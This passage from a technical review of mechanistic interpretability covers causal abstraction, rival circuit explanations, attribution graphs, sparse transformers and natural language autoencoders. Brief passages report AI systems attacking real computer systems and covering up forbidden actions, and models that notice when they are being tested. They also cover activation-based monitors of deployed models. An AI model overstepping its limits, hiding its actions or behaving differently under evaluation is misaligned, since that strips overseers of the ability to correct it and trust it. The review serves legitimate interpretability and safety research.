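Even if such an explanation exists, people may not be able to understand it. A network could rely on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which are essential to its calculations but impossible to translate into human terms. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that this is rare. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people unlimited time, memory aids and good teaching, but the explanation must be fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of weights in the network.

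Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no arguments for its truth. They have not yet defined the class of complexity it applies to. They argue that research into mechanisms depends on at least the weak form, and that refuting it would give researchers reason to reconsider their work. Execution traces do not settle whether the principle is true, because a trace guarantees a complete causal account but does not guarantee that the account is intelligible.

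### Several incompatible accounts of one network

Networks A and B have different causal accounts because they are different networks. A harder problem arises when a single network has several accounts that all pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried both usual research strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, and then work out what its neurons compute. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions.

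Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, more than 45,000 in total. When the researchers started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found that both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. There were 159 such matches, not counting those that were narrower versions of others.

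A single neuron can have rival interpretations. Suppose it computes ρ(x1 + x2), so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. We can read it as x1 OR x2 if we count only 0 as "off", or as x1 AND x2 if we count both 0 and 1 as "off". The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these readings, but in the XOR network it often did not.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. These figures leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

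Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This suggests the problem extends beyond logic gates, although the experiment is still far from a test on a modern language model.

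Several explanations of a network can be true at once. In network A, h represents "income and collateral" and k represents "refuse the loan", which are different stages of the same calculation. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Some of their 85 circuits may differ only by an extra connection, so the raw totals probably overstate the real disagreement. The finding that two different algorithms fit the same network is harder to dismiss.

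These results weaken the second use of the "no miracles" argument. If thousands of incompatible explanations can pass a test, an explanation can pass it without being true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that their test is stricter because it requires an explanation to predict the activations at every layer. The interpretations in the XOR network also had to be consistent from layer to layer, but only after each activation had been reduced to 0 or 1.

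### When any algorithm can fit any network

So far, each variable of the small model has corresponded to its own group of neurons. In larger networks, information about a property is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back into ordinary activations and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's outputs agree with the small model's as often as possible.

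Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions in the space of activations, and it is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that under five assumptions, some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task fit any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

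- the possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible output can be produced by some pattern of activations;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input leaves its own distinct pattern in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the input, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and choose activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation attributed to the network. This cannot happen with Network B, because its hidden layer is identical for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). In real language models, however, different inputs usually produce different activations. Sutter and colleagues show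 that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training, if one ignores rounding.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

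Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest model they came close to a perfect fit only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps reveal the real mechanism, but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

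The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on new cases or that anyone can learn it from limited data. Testing on new names and comparing the results with those for an untrained network can therefore expose many spurious explanations, though an explanation that passes both checks may not be the only one.

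### Choosing between accounts that pass

One response is to accept that there may be no single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and compare the situation with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Perhaps an explanation only needs to let people predict and control a network. In a dispute over patching, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network.

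This is reasonable for a specific, well-tested use, but it is less reassuring for safety, because explanations that predict the same results for every intervention tried so far may predict different results for the next one.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose stricter tests in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They object that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so they require the intermediate steps to agree as well, and they check each step both separately and as part of the whole sequence. The second check matters because errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole sequence is right only about 37% of the time. They also replace parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the explanation and check that the output stays the same. These requirements would expose many loose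 explanations, but they do not limit how complicated the translation between activations and concepts may be, so they do not by themselves solve the problem Sutter and colleagues identified.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between rival explanations by the qualities that scientists value in theories, especially simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts data that were not available when it was devised. The map that failed on new names was not fruitful. Simplicity is less decisive, since it did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues.

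Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, rather than which algorithm each uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of its parent network or those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either network, and 0 if they are always closer to their parent.

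Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method also detected degrees of similarity. In pre-trained language models, it largely reproduced a difference between two model families that other researchers had found.

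The method can show that two networks work alike without showing how either works. That would be useful if researchers understood the smaller network and wanted to apply the explanation to the larger one. But the method depends on correctly identifying the irrelevant components, which is difficult when many circuits fit equally well. It also compares activations with linear maps, so it still makes the assumption that Sutter and colleagues questioned.

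*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory for selecting one explanation. An explanation must describe each part of the network well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen margin of error. The best explanation is the shortest one that meets this requirement. The accuracy requirement rules out descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part but doesn't give enough information to reconstruct any of them.

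One proposal for finding short explanations is to rewrite the network as a combination of simpler parts without changing what it computes. A rewrite is worth making if it shortens the description of the network by at least as much as it lengthens the explanation of what the parts mean to a human. This criterion penalizes complexity, so it discourages the elaborate maps that make any algorithm fit.

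The length of a network's description can be measured, but how hard its parts are to understand depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues therefore measure length in a way that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find easier to understand. If those expectations are right, every rewrite that shortens the description also improves the explanation. This choice builds the weak form of Explanatory Optimism into the measure. They stress that their theorems do not assume the principle, and that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description will fail.

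They present no experiments, and the practical version of the theory has a loophole. The strict version requires each part of the network to be equivalent to whatever replaces it, but the practical version compares only the outputs of the whole network, within a margin of error. On the eight loan applications, a researcher could therefore replace network B with network A and explain B by a calculation that B never performs.

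## How much of the causal chain has been recovered in language models

Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate circuit in their XOR network because it had only six hidden neurons. Nobody can do that for a language model with billions of weights, so researchers usually take a single prediction and try to recover the steps that contributed most to it. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for doing this. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

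### How researchers build an attribution graph

Most language models are transformers, which contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each token with ordinary neurons.

Because single neurons seldom have a clear meaning, the first step is to swap the MLP neurons for internal features that are easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. It builds on the transcoder of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, which imitates one MLP layer with a wider layer in which few units are active at once. In the cross-layer version, each internal feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, the calculation is

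aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ,ℓ aℓ

where xℓ is the list of activations that the layer reads, aℓ lists how active each internal feature is, ŷℓ is the imitated MLP output, and E and D are matrices of weights. JumpReLU replaces every number below a threshold with zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises internal features for being active, so only a few take part in any one calculation. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which 235 are active at each token on average. Researchers label an internal feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

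Ameisen and colleagues tested the imitation on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the model's on only half of them. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which make up the difference between the imitated and the real MLP outputs. They also reuse the factors that rescaled activations in the original run and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrected replacement then reproduces the model's activations and output exactly, but only for that prompt.

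Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one internal feature on another linear. Each effect is an arrow in the graph and equals the activity of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature adds up the effects it receives and becomes active if the sum exceeds its threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. If a matrix A holds the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, the influence along all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, where Aⁿ covers paths of n steps. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers choose how far to prune. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error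 terms or discarded nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.58 for one with 27. After pruning, researchers group nodes with similar meanings by hand.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of internal features in that model and check whether other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

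### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model works out the state first and then the capital, and also that it memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates internal features for Dallas, which activate others for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both routes lead to a group of features that raises the logit for "Austin". The model also uses shortcuts that bypass the Texas features.

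When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group in the model itself, the Texas and Austin groups weakened but the group for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then answered with the capital of another state. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the state. They ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which internal features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention on a small causal model whose only intermediate variable is the state. The explanation also meets Woodward's requirement, because it correctly predicts how the answer changes with the state. But the experimenters chose how strongly to activate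 the new group, and replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses the state, but weaker evidence that the effect sizes in the graph are accurate.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published examples, which are successes, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

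One large gap is that a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved, because the attention patterns are frozen. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, in which attention picks out that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Likewise, when the model chooses answer B to a question about the year World War II ended, the graph does not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct.

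Later work has filled part of this gap. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added statement suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Features that detect harm interacted with features linked to refusal, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. This is strong causal evidence, though only for one narrow behaviour.

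Error terms leave another gap because they affect later nodes but are themselves unexplained. In one test, scrambled spelling and capital letters disguised a request for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive internal features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name suppresses these features and the model outputs a made-up fact about that person, their inactivity is part of the explanation.

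The labels researchers give to a model's internal features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by several rough methods in parallel, some estimating the size of the sum and others working out its last digit. When they relied only on examples of text, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can catch such mistakes in addition by checking when a feature is active on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Mistakes would be harder to notice for a subject like refusal, because nobody can list every case.

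### The same values by a different route

A replacement can also match the model's activations while calculating them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder can turn a calculation of several successive steps into a sum of single steps.

The same thing can happen with network A. Its second hidden neuron is k = ρ(x3 − h), so x1 and x2 affect k only through h. But on the eight binary inputs, k also equals x3 − ρ(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2). A replacement that calculated k this way, and h separately, would match both neurons on every loan application, but its graph would have no arrow from h to k. The two networks differ under intervention. For (1, 1, 1), setting h to 0 changes k from 0 to 1 in network A but has no effect on k in the replacement. Predicting the activations at every layer,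 the test that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour, is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism.

The penalty on active internal features can encourage such rewriting. Preliminary evidence of the problem comes from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes give very different circuits for the same behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues had tried to measure this danger. The influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also made matching interventions on the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew over later layers, so a graph is more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

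Other researchers have nonetheless taken up the method. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the internal workings of AI models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies the method to ESM2, a language model for protein sequences, and recovers 82–89% of the original performance. But performance measures only behaviour, so a replacement model could score highly while computing its outputs differently from the original.

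### Training a network to have few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to trace, instead of building a replacement for one that is hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

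Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind and another distinguishes single from double. Attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why attention selected the opening mark.

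The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models without forced zeros) that predicted text equally well. However, a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also had preliminary results from linking sparse models to existing dense ones. For now, the method mainly explains small models that researchers build for study.

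### Two research teams change their aims

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up ambitious reverse engineering in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they now try to solve problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence turns out well, choosing those that suit their strengths and judging progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes testing methods on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for safety problems in current models.

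Reverse engineering has produced some disappointing results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams extracted different internal features from the same model, and that many features were vaguer than their labels suggested. For practical work such as lie detection, using the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

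*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. A complete account of the mechanisms had proved difficult, and practical needs had become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

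Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is more tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Translating activations into text

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of the model being studied (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and layer and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from that description alone. Nobody knows the correct description in advance, so a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*).

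This goal alone does not require readable descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn a code that people can't read. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced the activations. During the main training, they then penalise the verbalizer for descriptions that differ too much from ordinary ones.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

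FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

Guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variation.

A description with a good score can still contain false statements. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may falsely add that the text names a particular king. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check important findings by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training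 data that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", internal features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. The autoencoder's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the same point also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, and passed the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

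These descriptions provide part of a causal account. Under Harding's conditions for representation, accurate reconstruction is evidence that the activations carry the information, and the rhyme experiment is evidence that the model uses it. But a description omits the steps that produced the activations and the steps that follow. For the Dallas prompt, a description that mentioned Texas would reveal an intermediate result without showing how the model reached it or whether it led to "Austin".

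A monitor may not need the rest of the chain, because a sign that a model suspects it is being tested can be useful even if nobody knows how the suspicion arose. The descriptions indicated this suspicion more often during evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluation more realistic.

*LatentQA*, another translation tool, trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. It can address a specific question, but researchers have to supply training examples whose answers they already know or can approximate. The Jacobian lens instead uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. Each map averages measurements of how strongly later values respond to small changes in earlier ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a version that in effect discards the noisiest measurements is more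 reliable at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Like the autoencoder, the lens finds intermediate results without tracing the whole path between them.

### The case for continuing towards a full explanation

Many researchers still want to recover the whole causal chain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists complete mechanistic understanding as one of six orientations in current research. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work on reverse engineering.

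Methods that explain only part of a network are poor at showing that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that finding nothing dangerous with their method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant calculation. A text description that leaves out a fifth or more of the variation has the same limitation. Lindsey and colleagues also argued for exploring networks with few assumptions, since a test designed for one suspected mechanism will not reveal one that nobody suspected.

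In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that full explanation is also more achievable than most of the field believes, because most neurons are intelligible as they are. Transcoders are popular because researchers think networks have more concepts than neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The most famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape that they share. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

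thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, reproduces Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range separately, as two poles. About 90% of the poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, and argues that the work gets easier as it progresses because every explained neuron limits the possible explanations of its neighbours.

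If this is right, researchers could trace circuits in the network itself and avoid the errors and detours of a replacement. thezvi considers the work important but some of the reaction overblown, and notes that the 90% figure is not comparable with an earlier one of 1.7%. A determined reader may also be able to find a theme in almost any neuron. Cammarata describes one as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A label that specific should predict which new texts activate the neuron, and checking those predictions would be a good test of the label.

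Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have to explain the connections between neurons. For the Dallas prompt, they would need to find which neurons carry the information that the state is Texas, how attention moves that information to the end of the sentence, and how much of the answer comes from the shortcut instead.

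## Why an exact logical formula exists but cannot be read

Finding a logical formula seems easier than finding a causal chain, because the formula must give the network's output for every input but doesn't have to describe how the neurons produce it. Such a formula always exists, and a mechanical procedure can generate it when the input features are binary.

### From the truth table to a formula

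The recipe takes each row of the truth table with output 1 and writes an AND that is true only in that row. For the row (0, 1, 0) of Φ, this is NOT x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3. It then joins the ANDs with ORs. Φ is 1 in five rows, so the recipe gives five ANDs, which simplify to

(x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3.

The recipe also covers images and texts of limited length, because a computer stores them as strings of zeros and ones.

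A function has many formulas. This one is also correct for Φ:

(x1 OR NOT x3) AND (x2 OR NOT x3).

The first formula lists the ways to get a loan, and the second lists the conditions that every applicant must meet. The first resembles network A, where h computes x1 AND x2. The second resembles network B, where g1 is 1 exactly when x1 OR NOT x3 is false, and g2 is 1 exactly when x2 OR NOT x3 is false. But both formulas are true of both networks, because a formula describes what a network outputs for each input, not how it computes that output.

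Trained networks vary in the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. All 30 perform their task with 100% accuracy, but the smallest circuit that passed the researchers' test had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### If-then rules for continuous inputs

Inputs such as income or brightness can take any value in a range, so they have no truth table. A ReLU network still has a finite list of exact rules. Each neuron is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of zero. Once it is settled which neurons are active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. Each possible combination of active neurons therefore gives one rule. For inputs between 0 and 1, network A has three:

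- If x1 + x2 ≤ 1, the output is 1 − x3.
- If x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 > x1 + x2 − 1, the output is x1 + x2 − x3.
- If x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 ≤ x1 + x2 − 1, the output is 1.

Network B needs five rules over the same range.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feed-forward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, with a linear formula at the end of each branch. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives a procedure for building such trees. The procedure splits a branch on a neuron only if some inputs that reach the branch activate the neuron and others do not, which avoids branches that no input could follow.

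### How long the formula becomes

A single neuron with 21 binary input features, ρ(x1 + … + x21 − 10), is active when at least 11 of the features are 1. Writing this rule as an OR of ANDs takes 352,716 ANDs, one for each way of choosing 11 of the 21 features.

No other choice of ANDs would make the formula shorter. Take an input with exactly 11 ones. Some AND in the formula must be true of it, and that AND must require all 11 ones. If it left one out, the formula would still be true when that input feature changed to 0, even though only 10 ones would remain. An AND that requires one set of 11 ones is false for every other input with exactly 11, so each of these inputs needs its own AND.

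Parity is worse. The parity of 20 binary input features is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one feature changes the output, so each AND must include all 20 features and can cover only one row of the table. Half of the rows have output 1, so the formula needs 524,288 ANDs. A network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons can compute the same function.

Lists of linear rules can also grow quickly. A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, although no input produces some of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) studied the regions of input space in which a single linear formula applies, and found six definitions of such a region in the literature. Depending on the definition, one network with two input features and six hidden neurons has from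 three to seven regions. Counting the regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

*AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, shows that this is a practical problem even for small networks. The center trained recurrent networks to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, the network had 10 weights, and the researchers checked its linear rules one by one and accounted for its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. For lists of three, the network had 32 weights, and they more or less understood it after using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They could not fully explain a network with 432 weights that handled lists of ten. Each extra number adds a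 step to the calculation, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Researchers identified what several neurons in the largest network compute and used the same idea to build a network by hand. The handmade network was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in their design, so it performs the task well without fully explaining the trained network.

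### Which words the formula may use

The rule with 352,716 ANDs can be stated briefly in English as "at least 11 of the 21 are on". The formula is long because it is written in a language that has AND, OR and NOT but no way to count.

A decision diagram is another way to represent the same functions. Each node tests one input feature, and the result determines the next node or the output. Different paths can lead to the same node. A diagram for Φ can test x3 first and output 1 if x3 is 0. Otherwise it tests x1 and outputs 0 if x1 is 0. If x1 is 1, it tests x2 and outputs its value. For "at least 11 of 21", paths with the same number of 1s so far can merge, so 121 nodes are enough. Parity of 20 input features needs only 39 nodes.

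A richer language doesn't always help. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 binary input features, far more than there are short descriptions in any language, so most of these functions have no short description. Trained networks may compute unusually simple functions, but someone still has to find a language that describes them briefly in words readers understand. For example, giving the whole network a name would reduce its formula to one word without explaining anything. Researchers who try to decompile transformers into readable programs also have to choose such a language.

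Logical formulas suit some networks well. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks to compute formulas and looked for the logic in the signs of the weights. The neuron h in network A, which computes a single AND, is the simplest case. In the trained networks, the input features of each AND feed the same group of neurons, and every neuron in the group computes that AND. Groups for different ANDs overlap slightly, so single neurons look confusing. For some networks, Adler and colleagues recovered the whole calculation from the weights alone.

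Most of these networks had one hidden layer, and most of the tasks were already short formulas. The experiments show that training can produce a readable formula when one exists, but they are weak evidence that one exists for an image classifier or a language model.

### What the variables stand for

The formula for Φ is easy to understand partly because x1 means "has a steady income". In a formula for an image classifier, the variables are pixels. A clause such as "pixel 97 is white and pixel 130 is black" is clear, but it doesn't explain why the picture shows a dog. Linear rules are even harder to interpret, because each condition can compare a weighted sum of all the pixels with a threshold.

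A formula over internal features, such as "wheels AND windows", would be more informative. But researchers can mislabel these features, so a formula could match the activations exactly and its English translation could still be false.

### Short rules that are almost right

If the exact formula is too long, a shorter one may be nearly as accurate. The rule "approve the loan if it is not large", or NOT x3, agrees with Φ in seven of the eight rows. The only exception is (1, 1, 1), the prediction to be explained.

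The rate of agreement also depends on which inputs people test. If 99% of applicants ask for small loans, NOT x3 is right at least 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every large loan that the bank approves. A high score over many inputs is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right about an unusual case, and people are especially likely to ask for explanations of unusual cases.

A useful approximation has to be right about the prediction and about the alternatives the person has in mind, so checking it only on the input in question, though easy, is not enough. "Approve everyone" gives the right answer for (1, 1, 1), but it fails Woodward's requirement because it is wrong about what would happen without collateral.

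### Exact decision diagrams for small image classifiers

In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) wrote out the exact function of some small image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. After training, they gave every neuron a step activation, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so each neuron computed a logical function of zeros and ones. They then converted the neurons into logical circuits, connected the circuits and turned the result into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the diagrams described above.

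| Digits | Accuracy on test images | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

These diagrams are exact for all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible images. Few people would learn much from reading 5,900 nodes, but a computer can use the diagram to answer questions that would otherwise require going through the images. For example, Shi and colleagues calculated how many pixels must change, on average over all possible images, before the prediction changes. The average was 11.77 for the first network that distinguished 1 from 2 and 3.62 for the second, although the two networks were similarly accurate. The researchers also found that the network for 0 and 1 ignored a block of pixels near the middle of the image.

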